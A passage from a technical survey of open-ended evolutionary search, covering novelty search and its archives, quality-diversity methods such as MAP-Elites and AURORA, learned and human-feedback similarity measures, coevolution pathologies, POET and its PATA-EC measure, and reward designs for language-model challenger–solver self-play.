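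Kistemaker and Whiteson generalise this point. They define a controller's potential as the probability that its descendants will reach a given fitness after a given number of mutations. Treating controllers with the same potential as different wastes effort, while treating controllers with very different potential as the same can hide the one worth pursuing. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a realistic problem without solving it first, so in practice the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect success, though not how. The designer's knowledge is therefore part of the anchor, and learned behaviour measures are meant to replace that knowledge.

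### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley's remedy for spaces that are too large was minimal criteria novelty search. As Kistemaker and Whiteson describe it, a behaviour that fails a set condition has its novelty reduced to zero:

$$\rho_{\text{mc}}(x) = \begin{cases} \rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the criterion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The idea comes from biology, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce to continue their lineage. In the open maze, a designer could require robots to finish within the original outline. This rule would replace the missing walls, because a robot that finished in the empty area outside would score zero however far it had driven.

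A condition like this doesn't reward robots for getting closer to the goal, so it doesn't lead them into the dead ends near it. Adding a fitness score to the novelty score would also discourage aimless exploration, but Woolley and Stanley warn that it can reintroduce deception. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis still think a boundless space requires some selection pressure towards quality (*Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, 2018).

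Setting the condition takes care. If it is so strict that no robot in the first population meets it, every score is zero and selection has nothing to work with. If it is too loose, the search can wander as before. The condition also has to come from somewhere, and in minimal criteria novelty search it comes from people who know what useful behaviours have in common. (POET applies minimal criteria between two populations, its obstacle courses and its walkers.)

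People can also add their judgement while the search runs. Woolley and Stanley asked six users, all familiar with evolutionary algorithms, to pick promising behaviours from a screen. The users could breed from their choices, start a short novelty search from them, or optimise them for fitness. On the closed hard maze, about 32 choices per run cut the average number of evaluations from 33,320 to 7,481. The users could see the whole maze, but knowing the route can't explain all of the gain, because search with the waypoint reward, which contained the route, still took more than three times as many evaluations.

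### When the archive loses its records

Without an archive, novelty search compares behaviours only with the current population, so old behaviours can look new again once the population has moved on. An archive that deletes entries has the same problem. If the archive on the number line lost 4.5 and 6, the score of a behaviour at 5 would rise back from 0.75 to 3.5. People who want new behaviours would still consider the behaviour old, so this rise would be a form of drift.

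When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. It took an average of 38,324 evaluations, which was not significantly different from the result with an unlimited archive. Lehman and Stanley suggest that the population may have changed too much to return to the behaviours that the archive had dropped.

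*BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) looked for this kind of cycling by re-scoring each generation's behaviours with later versions of the criterion. If the search keeps track of where it has been, these scores should fall and stay low. They did so in a closed maze when the archive could hold 10,000 entries.

In the second test, Salehi and colleagues used a simulated four-legged "ant" in a larger maze and described each behaviour by 16 points along the ant's path. The archives could hold 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 entries and gained 10 in each generation, so even the largest was full after about 600 generations. The scores of old behaviours fell at first and then rose, in one case above their starting level. Larger archives seemed to reduce the problem. The evidence is limited because they ran each version only three times and also rewarded the ants for visiting three target areas. Every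 version found a solution within the first hundred generations, so the cycling didn't prevent success.

Returning to behaviours already explored can also be useful. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) tested a search whose possible behaviours lay along a spiral. The program measured distance straight across the spiral instead of along the curve, which gave lower novelty scores towards the centre. Without an archive, the search stayed near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, it moved outwards until the outer turns had filled up, then back towards the centre, and continued in ever smaller swings until it had covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to make the search turn back, and it succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000 entries.

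In this case the archive caused backtracking, because it had recorded the outer turns and so made the neglected centre comparatively novel. In the ant maze, by contrast, the search cycled because behaviours became novel again as it lost its record of them.

Surprise search predicts upcoming behaviours from trends in recent generations and rewards candidates for departing from the prediction. A candidate that returns to earlier behaviour can therefore score well. Gravina and colleagues suspect that this ability to backtrack explains why a hybrid of surprise search and novelty search did best in their tests on 60 mazes.

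### Does novelty search explore uniformly?

If the archive keeps directing the search towards neglected areas, novelty search might eventually sample all behaviours evenly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work showing that novelty search tends to sample the behaviour space uniformly. In *BR-NS*, the archive for the closed maze spread out in this way.

Sampling behaviours evenly is very different from picking controllers at random. If most random networks drive into the nearest wall, random picks will bunch together in a few places, and reaching the rest of the maze evenly takes a good deal of search. Doncieux and colleagues also hypothesise that, even after the search has reached the edges of the space, the pressure continues to favour "evolvable" individuals, whose offspring readily produce different behaviours. The order in which the search reaches places also matters,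 because a run that stops at the first solution may end long before its coverage is even.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object to the claim that novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the long run. They argue that a search with an archive should do better because it can use its record of where it has been. They distinguish two competing aims, spreading quickly across a space and leaving no large holes in it.

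To illustrate this, they grew archives directly in mathematical spaces, without robots or controllers. On an unbounded plane, picking parents from the whole archive became less and less efficient, because most parents lay in its interior, surrounded by earlier points. Picking parents only from the newest tenth of the archive spread it faster but left gaps. Covering the space evenly was much harder in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, small balls drawn around the archive's points filled about 0.5 per cent of the available volume, while the best possible arrangement would have filled 37 per cent.

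A search can also cover a space evenly only if the space is bounded, because an infinite space has no uniform distribution. In the open maze, the time limit restricted how far robots could drive, but they could still reach a large area outside. If that area were fifty times the size of the maze, only about 2 per cent of robots in a perfectly even search would finish inside the maze.

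## Quality-diversity and learned measures of difference

A novelty score gives a clumsy gait and an efficient one the same reward if both are equally new. Quality-diversity methods use two measures. A fitness function measures how good a solution is, and a *descriptor*, the field's usual name for a behaviour characterisation, measures what kind of solution it is. Solutions compete on fitness only against others of a similar kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, liken competition without this restriction to a race between bacteria and bears, a comparison they credit to Lehman and Stanley.

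### MAP-Elites

To run MAP-Elites, a user first chooses a fitness measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions of interest, such as its height and weight. The program cuts each dimension into intervals, which together form a grid, and then works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in one cell, keep the fittest.
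2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant, called the *elite*.
3. Test the copy to find its fitness and descriptor.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its own descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the elite there. Discard the loser.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found ancestors in many parts of the grid, so a solution of one kind can lead to one of another kind.

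Let $f(x)$ be the fitness of solution $x$ and $c(x)$ its cell. At step $t$, the solution enters the grid if

$$f(x) > b_t(c(x)),$$

where $b_t(c)$ is the highest fitness that any earlier solution achieved in cell $c$. Because the fitness function and the grid are fixed, only this bar changes, and it can rise but never fall. If the fastest tall, heavy robot so far runs at 0.5 metres a second, one that runs at 0.4 will fail now and at every later step. History therefore affects which solutions get in, but it cannot reverse the order of two solutions in the same cell. This assumes that tests are repeatable. With noisy tests, one lucky score can keep better solutions out of a cell indefinitely.

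Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on neural networks that had to report whether patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid and found better solutions within it. It also found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune describe these data as preliminary.

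### Novelty search with local competition

Lehman and Stanley's earlier method, novelty search with local competition, does not use a grid. It gives each candidate the usual novelty score and a second score for how many it outperforms of its 15 nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population. The search favours candidates that no rival beats on both scores, as Gravina and colleagues explain.

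The fitness function and the distance formula are fixed here too, but the neighbours used for comparison change. Suppose a gait that covers 4 metres outperforms 12 of its 15 neighbours. Fifty generations later, faster gaits of the same style have appeared, and it outperforms only 3. If the population then moves away from that style and few of the faster gaits entered the archive, the same gait could again outperform 12. In MAP-Elites, by contrast, the fitness needed to take over a cell cannot fall.

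Mouret and Clune add that early in a run, a candidate's nearest neighbours may be nothing like it, so the competition isn't really local. The local scores are also compared globally, so the search concentrates wherever some solution has the largest lead over its neighbours, until that lead shrinks. They call the resulting pressure "complex and ever-changing". On the retina problem, even random sampling covered more of the grid than this method, and they could not explain why.

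Many later algorithms keep a single archive but use a distance threshold instead of cells. A solution enters if it is far enough from everything stored, or if it is fitter than its closest neighbour, which it then replaces. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn of an "erosion effect" in such archives. If the outermost solution on a number line is at 10, a fitter one at 9.5 may replace it, and a still fitter one at 9 may replace that. The edge of the archive then moves inward, even though each replacement follows the rule.

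### Learning the descriptor from the archive

In all these methods, a person decides which features make two solutions different. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) tests AURORA, a method that removes that decision, on simulated robots. The robot records raw sensory data, such as a final image of 12,288 numbers. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild the original, reduces the recording to about ten numbers, which serve as the descriptor.

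AURORA alternates between two phases. First it searches in the usual way, with a distance threshold. Then it trains the autoencoder further on the recordings of every solution in the archive and recomputes all their descriptors. These updates come at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, with widening gaps. The threshold $d_{\min}$ also changes, according to

$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min}\bigl(1 + K(n - N)\bigr),$$

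where $n$ is the number of stored solutions, $N$ is the target number and $K$ is a small constant. An overfull archive therefore raises the threshold. At regular intervals, AURORA empties the archive and readmits only the solutions that pass under the current descriptors and threshold.

In an invented example, each walking robot records its final tilt and the distance it covered. A crude encoder replaces the autoencoder and keeps whichever of the two numbers varies more across the archive. Solutions must be at least 2 apart on that number.

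| Walker | Tilt (degrees) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 10 |
| E | −3 | 20 |

The archive initially holds only A, B and C. Tilt varies more than distance among them, so the encoder keeps tilt, and A and B are 6 apart. D and E then enter because their tilts are new. With them included, distance varies more than tilt, so the retrained encoder keeps distance instead. A and B now have the same descriptor, 1, even though neither walker has changed, and only the fitter of the two survives when the archive readmits its contents.

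The loss can be permanent. If the encoder later switched back to tilt, the search would have to find the discarded walker again. *Loreley* (2026), which describes a system that evolves computer programs with language models, acknowledges the same problem. The system refits its descriptor during the search and never reconsiders programs it discarded under an earlier descriptor, so the contents of its archive depend on when the refits happened.

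Whether the merger of A and B counts as drift depends on what people want. The standard has got worse if they want a variety of postures and better if tilt is just noise, but the encoder has no information about which is true.

### How well learned descriptors work

Grillotti and Cully ran AURORA 20 times on each of three tasks: a maze robot, a six-legged walker and an arm that pushes an air-hockey puck. They measured coverage by dividing the possible final positions into 1,600 squares and counting how many the archive had reached. AURORA covered nearly as many squares as a version that used final position as its hand-written descriptor, though it wasn't programmed to treat position as important. It also found behaviours that differed in ways the hand-written descriptor ignored, such as different routes for the puck to the same spot, and in some runs the walker rolled onto its back. *Neuroevolution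 is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise found that AURORA's learned descriptors reduced performance very little when robots had to adapt to changed conditions.

People still anchored these runs by choosing the sensor. In all three tasks, the final position could be computed from the recording, so the encoder could learn it.

The loop worked less well in one variant, where Grillotti and Cully favored parents whose recordings the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, on the theory that these were surprising. The walker's coverage rose, then dropped significantly after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that the archive filled with outliers, which made poor training data and so damaged the autoencoder. If so, the selection rule was rewarding the autoencoder's errors and feeding them back into its training. Updating the encoder too rarely also reduced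 coverage, because each update then changed many descriptors at once.

In the maze, the encoder came to assign very different two-number descriptors to robots that finished side by side. When Grillotti and Cully trained a fresh encoder on the same final archive, this problem largely disappeared. The old encoder's faults therefore came partly from the order in which it had received the data, and inspecting the archive alone would not have revealed them.

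A learned descriptor can also be stable and still measure the wrong thing. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) argues that its learned grid will stop changing once training converges, but the grid could still be a poor one. An autoencoder preserves whatever helps it rebuild a recording, which may not be what people care about. With handwritten digits, *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) found that this kind of training put 3, 5 and 8 in overlapping regions because they look alike.

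One remedy is to learn the space before the search begins, from data the search didn't produce. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) does this with a model that has already learned how a robot's actions affect its environment. The paper contrasts this with descriptors learned from an archive, which are limited by the archive's contents. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) instead keeps training the encoder, but mixes in stored recordings from earlier tasks and then re-encodes all the old archives.

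### Tying difference to a task

Covering everything a robot can do wastes space on behaviours nobody needs. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) extended AURORA with a task, such as walking to a series of targets. Every ten iterations, a planner attempts the task with the stored behaviours, and the program records which ones it used. The program then divides a new solution's distances from its neighbours by its average distance from the 15 nearest of these useful behaviours. The distances double when that average is 0.5 and shrink to a quarter when it is 4, so solutions near useful ones pass the threshold more easily.

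Over ten runs, this version needed fewer actions than AURORA to reach each target. When the task was to move forward quickly, its archive was less varied overall but more varied among walkers that covered at least 1.4 metres. The list of useful behaviours comes from the archive and keeps changing, but the task stays fixed, so a behaviour stays on the list only while it remains useful for that task.

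### Human feedback on similarity

People can also supply the measure of difference directly. In quality-diversity through human feedback, or QDHF, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use questions of the form "Is solution 2 or solution 3 more like solution 1?" If the answer is solution 2, training reduces

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr),$$

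where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the learned descriptors and $D$ is the distance between them. The quantity reaches zero once solution 3 is further from solution 1 than solution 2 is, by at least the margin $m$. QDHF asks about solutions from its current archive and updates the descriptor four times, the last time halfway through the run. After that, the measure of difference is frozen.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a ten-jointed arm that had to reach as many positions as possible, with 1,000 answers and 20 runs. The table gives the percentage of positions each method reached at any time and the percentage still represented in its final archive.

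| Method | Reached at any time | In the final archive |
|---|---|---|
| AURORA, autoencoder trained once | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| AURORA, autoencoder retrained | 63.2 | 18.9 |
| Feedback on random early solutions only | 62.7 | 34.1 |
| QDHF | 77.3 | 59.9 |
| MAP-Elites with true positions | 79.5 | 79.5 |

AURORA reached many positions but kept few of them. The version without retraining kept about as few, so retraining can't be the main reason. More likely, the learned descriptors misrepresented the scale of differences between positions, so many distinct positions fell into the same cell. All the methods in this test used a fixed grid, which may explain why AURORA did so much worse here than with its own adjustable threshold.

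The third row shows a drawback of freezing a standard early. Its descriptor came from equally accurate answers, but those answers all concerned random arms, and the descriptor was worse at describing the better solutions that came later. QDHF had a much smaller advantage on a maze task, where its final archive covered 27.2 per cent of positions, compared with 21.0 to 23.7 per cent for the versions of AURORA.

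In the arm test, a program instead of people answered the questions, using the true positions, so the result shows what the method can do with reliable answers. Reversing 5 per cent of the answers made little difference, and QDHF outperformed the other learned measures even with 20 per cent reversed. The descriptor's accuracy on answers kept out of training rose and fell with the quality of the search. That accuracy closely resembles the agreement measure $A_t$ applied to judgments of similarity, and it gives a way to check a learned descriptor while the search runs.

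For images, Ding and colleagues used DreamSim, a model of human judgment trained on 20,000 human-labelled sets of three images. By DreamSim's measure, QDHF's pictures were more varied than the best-scoring pictures from ordinary sampling, but this was expected because DreamSim had also provided the answers used in training. A blind study with human raters is better evidence. The raters found QDHF's set more varied 66.7 per cent of the time and the other set more varied 24.8 per cent of the time. They preferred QDHF's set 58.4 per cent of the time and the other set 31.9 per cent.

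### Language models as the judge of both halves

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to measure both quality and diversity. For example, one model writes a short story, and a second estimates how good it is and where it falls between romance and horror. People choose the axes and divide them into cells in advance, and the judging model doesn't change during the run. As in MAP-Elites, the only part of the criteria that changes is the score a new story must beat in each cell.

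Human readers made 280 assessments of the resulting texts and those of rival methods. The judge matched a reader's choice of category 73 per cent of the time, as often as two readers matched each other. When both readers agreed, the judge matched them 82 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when they had not called the text neutral.

The quality scores were less reliable. They broadly followed the readers' ratings, but between 0.995 and 1 a higher score no longer meant a better text. Since the judge was fixed, this looks like over-optimisation and not drift. The method clearly outperformed repeated sampling from one fixed prompt on the judge's scores, but the two were almost equal on a combined human measure of quality and variety, at 0.772 and 0.767. However, readers saw only five texts from each set.

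Without the hand-written examples that started the search, the judge's scores hardly differed, but the human measure fell to 0.383. The kind of judge also mattered. When a cruder judge scored opinion pieces by their similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", the top-scoring texts came to resemble the phrase.

Fixed axes can still miss what people care about. When the axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. The paper suggests asking a language model to propose better axes, which would allow this part of the evaluation criteria to change too.

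More recent systems differ in which parts they change. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) evolves soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that steer a language model, and leaves the model's weights fixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains the model itself, using a reward that combines quality with a learned measure of whether answers differ in meaning. Because this measure compares answers with each other, an answer's reward can fall as the model produces more answers with the same meaning, even if its quality score stays the same. On five benchmarks, this training produced answers that were both better and more novel than those produced by training on quality alone.

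*Loreley* leaves the most questions unanswered, since both the programs in its archive and the descriptor that sorts them depend on earlier programs. A comparison with two simpler methods on one software repository was inconclusive, with results compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The search did keep a range of alternatives and use them as parents, but it is unknown whether programs that the descriptor places far apart are more useful starting points than programs it places close together.

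## POET and the coevolution of problems and solvers

Novelty search and MAP-Elites search for solutions to a problem that people have set. POET also generates the problems, and keeps them based on how its current solvers perform on them. Researchers already knew the risks of this arrangement from *coevolution*, in which two populations evolve together and each is used to test the other.

Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, traces the popularity of coevolution to an experiment that Hillis published in 1990. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. The shortest known network for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons. When Hillis tested his networks on random lists, the best one needed 64, partly because most networks could soon sort most of the lists, so the tests no longer showed which networks were better. He then evolved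 the lists too, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort, and found a network with 61 comparisons.

A score against current opponents changes its meaning when the opponents change. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that even the ranking of two individuals can reverse. Cartlidge compares the problem to A-levels, the school-leaving exams in England and Wales, where the pass rate had risen for 21 years in a row. The pass rate alone could not show whether the students had improved or the exams had become easier. Giving a small sample of students the same secret exam every year would help to distinguish the two, but coevolving populations have no such exam unless somebody adds one.

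### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case of *cycling*. If most of a population plays rock, paper scores best and spreads. Once paper is common, scissors scores best, and then rock does again. Each new majority beats the one before it, yet the population ends up where it began. Cartlidge describes a natural example in side-blotched lizards. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones. Biologists watched the proportions of the three types oscillate over six years.

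Early experiments with predator and prey robots consistently ended in cycles, according to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025). The robots improved at first, then began to abandon and rediscover the same strategies. They kept getting better against their current opponents but got worse against others that would later return.

A common remedy is to keep an archive of past champions and make newcomers compete against those as well. Cartlidge points out that as the archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of it, until the population is in effect evolving against a fixed test and can get stuck in the ways coevolution was supposed to prevent. The best of the four methods in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* kept no archive. It trained ten robots at a time against ten selected opponents, tested them against all 80 opponents in the population, and kept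 only those that outperformed existing robots. This filters out improvements that work only against the training opponents.

*Disengagement* happens when one side becomes so strong that scores no longer distinguish the individuals on the other. Suppose almost every evader escapes from every pursuer. The pursuers all score close to zero, and only the few evaders that some pursuers can catch still separate good pursuers from bad. But those evaders have the lowest scores on their own side, so selection gradually removes them. Once they are gone, selection cannot favour better pursuers over worse ones, and both populations change at random and can lose skills they had evolved.

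One countermeasure, Rosin's "phantom parasite", slightly reduces the score of any individual that beats every opponent, so a perfect record earns no more than a record with one defeat. The exam system had a similar difficulty in 2003, when 38.9 per cent of A-level mathematics students received an A and universities found it hard to choose among the best applicants.

In a *mediocre stable state*, both sides settle into a poor arrangement that neither gains by leaving. Cartlidge imagines one population that generates coin tosses and another that predicts them. Ideally, the tosses are random, the predictors guess heads and tails equally often, and every player wins half the time. But every player also wins half the time if half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, even though each predictor is then useless on its own. A generator that switches to only tails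 gains nothing, because it beats one group and loses to the other.

Two populations can also collude. Chess players who deliberately lose whenever they play Black share the points evenly without learning to play well. Sklar, Blair and Pollack warn that teachers and students can collude in a similar way, which matters for any system where one part sets problems for another. The problem-setter may set easy problems if it is rewarded when its pupil succeeds, or impossible ones if it is rewarded when its pupil fails.

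### Mazes and maze solvers

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, replaced competition between problems and solvers with a pass-or-fail condition for each. They evolved a population of mazes alongside neural networks that tried to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Neither side gained by defeating the other, and a maze that no network could solve left no offspring.

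A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of routes through them, and the mazes became more complex over time. The method relies on the two minimal criteria and on random variation, without the behaviour characterisation or archive that novelty search needs.

Wang and colleagues identify two limitations of the method. A network that has solved a maze gets no reward for solving it better. The method also rejects a maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training. Complexity can therefore increase only when a random change produces a harder maze that some network can already solve.

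### POET's loop

POET removes both limitations by training its solvers. It pairs each obstacle course with its own walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and begins with flat ground and an untrained walker. A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its surface. The program then works as follows:

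1. Find the courses whose walkers score at least 200, and make 512 altered copies of them. Give each new course a copy of its parent's walker.
2. Discard any new course on which that walker scores below 50 or above 300.
3. Rank the remaining courses by novelty. The score works as in novelty search, but it compares the courses' numbers, using the five nearest neighbours among current and past courses.
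4. Starting with the most novel, look for a better walker among those from other courses. Check the 50–300 limits again with the best one, and admit the course if it passes. Stop when enough courses have entered.
5. If there are now too many courses, retire the oldest along with their walkers.
6. Train each walker on its own course.
7. Test every walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If one of them beats a course's own walker, put a copy in its place.

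Training goes on throughout the run, while the other steps happen at intervals. (The paper's account of step 4 is inconsistent, because its description of the experiments says that the courses with the lowest scores enter first.)

The limits of 50 and 300 are fixed, but the courses that fall between them change as the walkers improve. A course with wide gaps might score 20 early in the run, 120 later, and 310 once the walkers have mastered gaps. POET would reject it at first as too hard, then admit it, and finally reject it as too easy. Unlike the maze experiment, POET can accept a course that no walker has completed, because a score of 50 requires only some progress.

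Like the walking reward, the threshold for a solved course never changes. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which usually means it walks reasonably efficiently. A walker's score does not rise when other walkers get worse, and a course gains nothing from being impossible. The limits in step 2 also guard against disengagement by excluding new courses that would give almost no information about the walker.

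POET can still lose skills. When it retires a course, it also removes the paired walker, and the walker's skill survives only if another walker has it too. The novelty ranking discourages POET from recreating the old course, because it compares new courses with the stored parameters of every course POET has ever admitted.

### Could the walkers have learned these courses directly?

Wang and colleagues tested how hard POET's courses were by training new walkers from scratch on three that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method as POET and made five attempts per course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps, all far below the 230 required for a course to count as solved. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop at the first dangerous obstacle, because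 standing still avoided the 100-point penalty for a fall. A reward meant to encourage walking therefore kept them from learning to cross the obstacles. This is another case of the deception Lehman and Stanley had described in mazes.

Wang and colleagues tested whether gradual training could avoid the trap. They started the walker on flat ground and, each time it scored 200, raised the difficulty of the obstacles a small step towards that of the target course. With as much training as POET had used, the walker often solved the easiest of three classes of target course but fell well short on the two harder classes.

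Both comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the targets were courses it had already solved. They show that POET solved courses the other methods could not, but not that it would solve a hard course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee this.

Much of the advantage seems to come from transfers between courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling. It gradually learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 POET copied it back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching walker. After the same amount of training, the upright gait scored 349 and the crouch 309. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET created and solved no courses in the hardest class.

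In the original POET, about half of attempted replacements succeeded, which suggested that some newcomers had won because of noise in the scores. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) therefore required a newcomer to beat the highest of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The replacement rate fell to about 22 per cent, and POET reached the same range of courses with about 80 per cent of the computation.

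### PATA-EC

The original POET measures how new a course is using the same numbers that generate it. This works only if people have chosen numbers that matter to how the walkers move. A slightly wider gap may require a completely different gait, while a large change in roughness may make no difference. The choice of numbers also limits the courses POET can generate, because there is no number for a cave, a ramp or anything else that its designers left out.

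Enhanced POET judges a course by which walkers do well on it. Its measure is called PATA-EC, short for "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization". To describe a course, the program does the following:

1. Test every current and archived walker on the course.
2. Raise very low scores to a fixed minimum and cut very high ones to a fixed maximum, so that degrees of total failure or complete mastery don't count.
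3. Replace the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

The distance between two courses is then the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. Wang and colleagues give the example of a walker that holds one leg in the air. It ranks last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps. The measure places the two courses far apart because they reward different abilities.

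Suppose there are three walkers, A, B and C, with 0.5 for the best and −0.5 for the worst.

| Course | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Z | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Courses X and Y put the walkers in the same order, so the distance between them is 0, even if one has gaps and the other has stairs. Course Z reverses the order. Its distance from X is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + (-1)^2} \approx 1.41.$$

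If a fourth walker, D, comes last on X and Z but first on Y, while the others keep their order, the four ranks become 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. The distance between X and Y rises from 0 to about 1.15, and the distance between X and Z falls from 1.41 to about 0.94. Y is now further from X than Z is, although no course has changed.

The new distances are better if D has an ability that Y requires and the other walkers lack, but worse if D's first place was luck. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a lead. Among three walkers, swapping the top two moves a course by 0.71 whether their scores differ by 1 point or 100, so chance can make two nearly identical courses look quite different. With more walkers, each swap should matter less.

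PATA-EC makes more of the standard depend on the run's own history, much as AURORA does when it retrains its descriptor. But every rank still comes from a score under the fixed walking reward, so PATA-EC cannot count a fall as a success. It may still fail to detect real differences between courses if the walkers all become similar.

Wang and colleagues first tested PATA-EC on the original kind of course, where the hand-chosen numbers were already a good measure. With PATA-EC, POET produced courses as varied and difficult as before but needed about 82 per cent more computation. The advantage of PATA-EC is that it also works with courses that nobody knows how to compare by hand. Enhanced POET draws its landscapes with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground height there. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolves this network, so the landscapes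 start simple and can become very intricate.

Wang and colleagues selected 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five POET runs. They tried two standard training methods on them, both directly and with a curriculum that raised flat ground to the course's full height in steps of 2 per cent. With comparable computation, these methods could solve early courses but again did much worse than POET on middle and late ones.

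### Counting new problems

A system that keeps changing its problems has no fixed endpoint, so it is hard to tell whether it is still making progress. Wang and colleagues proposed counting the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when the program tests it on every walker from the run so far, including archived ones, and if POET eventually solves it.

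Including archived walkers prevents POET from counting problems that earlier walkers could solve but current ones cannot. If the current walkers had lost the ability to cross gaps, a gap course like the earlier ones might look moderately difficult again, but an archived walker that still crossed it easily would keep it out of the count. POET must also solve each course for it to count, so generating impossible courses doesn't raise the total.

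Over five runs of each version, the count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after about 30,000 iterations, and was still climbing when the runs ended at 60,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, where a walker needs more training to reach the score that allows its course to reproduce. They do not publish the data behind this explanation. They also expect the count to stop rising eventually, because there must be a limit to the ground this walker can cross.

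Enhanced POET had a new course format, a new measure of novelty and a new transfer rule, so we can't separate their effects from the curves alone. The course format is probably the main reason for the difference. The original format could describe only a few regular obstacles, each with a maximum size, and it gradually ran out of new combinations.

ANNECS measures whether invention continues, but not whether the inventions are useful. A course that teaches a walker to land safely after a long fall adds one to the count, and so does a course with an odd arrangement of bumps that no earlier walker had mastered. A run could keep the count rising steadily by adding more courses of the second kind. Wang and colleagues consider a related objection, that POET may be wandering through possible problems almost at random. They answer by pointing to recordings of walkers that cross jagged ground or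 brace themselves for a landing. The recordings are reasonable evidence that some of the skills are worth having, but that evidence depends on human judgement rather than on ANNECS.

### Language models that set problems for each other

Since 2025, several systems have applied the same division of labour to language models. One copy of a model, the *challenger*, writes questions, and another, the *solver*, tries to answer each one several times. The share of attempts that succeed, $p$, gives an estimate of the question's difficulty. Reinforcement learning then trains the challenger to write questions of suitable difficulty and the solver to answer them.

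Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the rewards of several such systems side by side. In Absolute Zero, which uses programming tasks, the challenger receives $1 - p$ unless no attempt succeeds, in which case it receives nothing. In R-Zero, it receives

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for repetition. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the question earns 0.9 in Absolute Zero but only 0.2 in R-Zero before the penalty. If half the attempts succeed, it earns 0.5 in Absolute Zero and 1 in R-Zero. Absolute Zero's challenger therefore tries to write questions that the solver can only just answer, while R-Zero's aims for the middle. Both avoid disengagement at the hard end in roughly the way the phantom parasite does, by making complete victory over the solver unprofitable.

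SPICE also favors questions of middling difficulty. Its challenger writes questions from documents and gets the highest reward when the variance of the answers' scores is 0.25, which for right-or-wrong answers means that half are right. Yu and colleagues' R-Few keeps R-Zero's reward but also filters the solver's training questions, including human-written ones, for middling difficulty, with limits set at 0.3 and 0.7.

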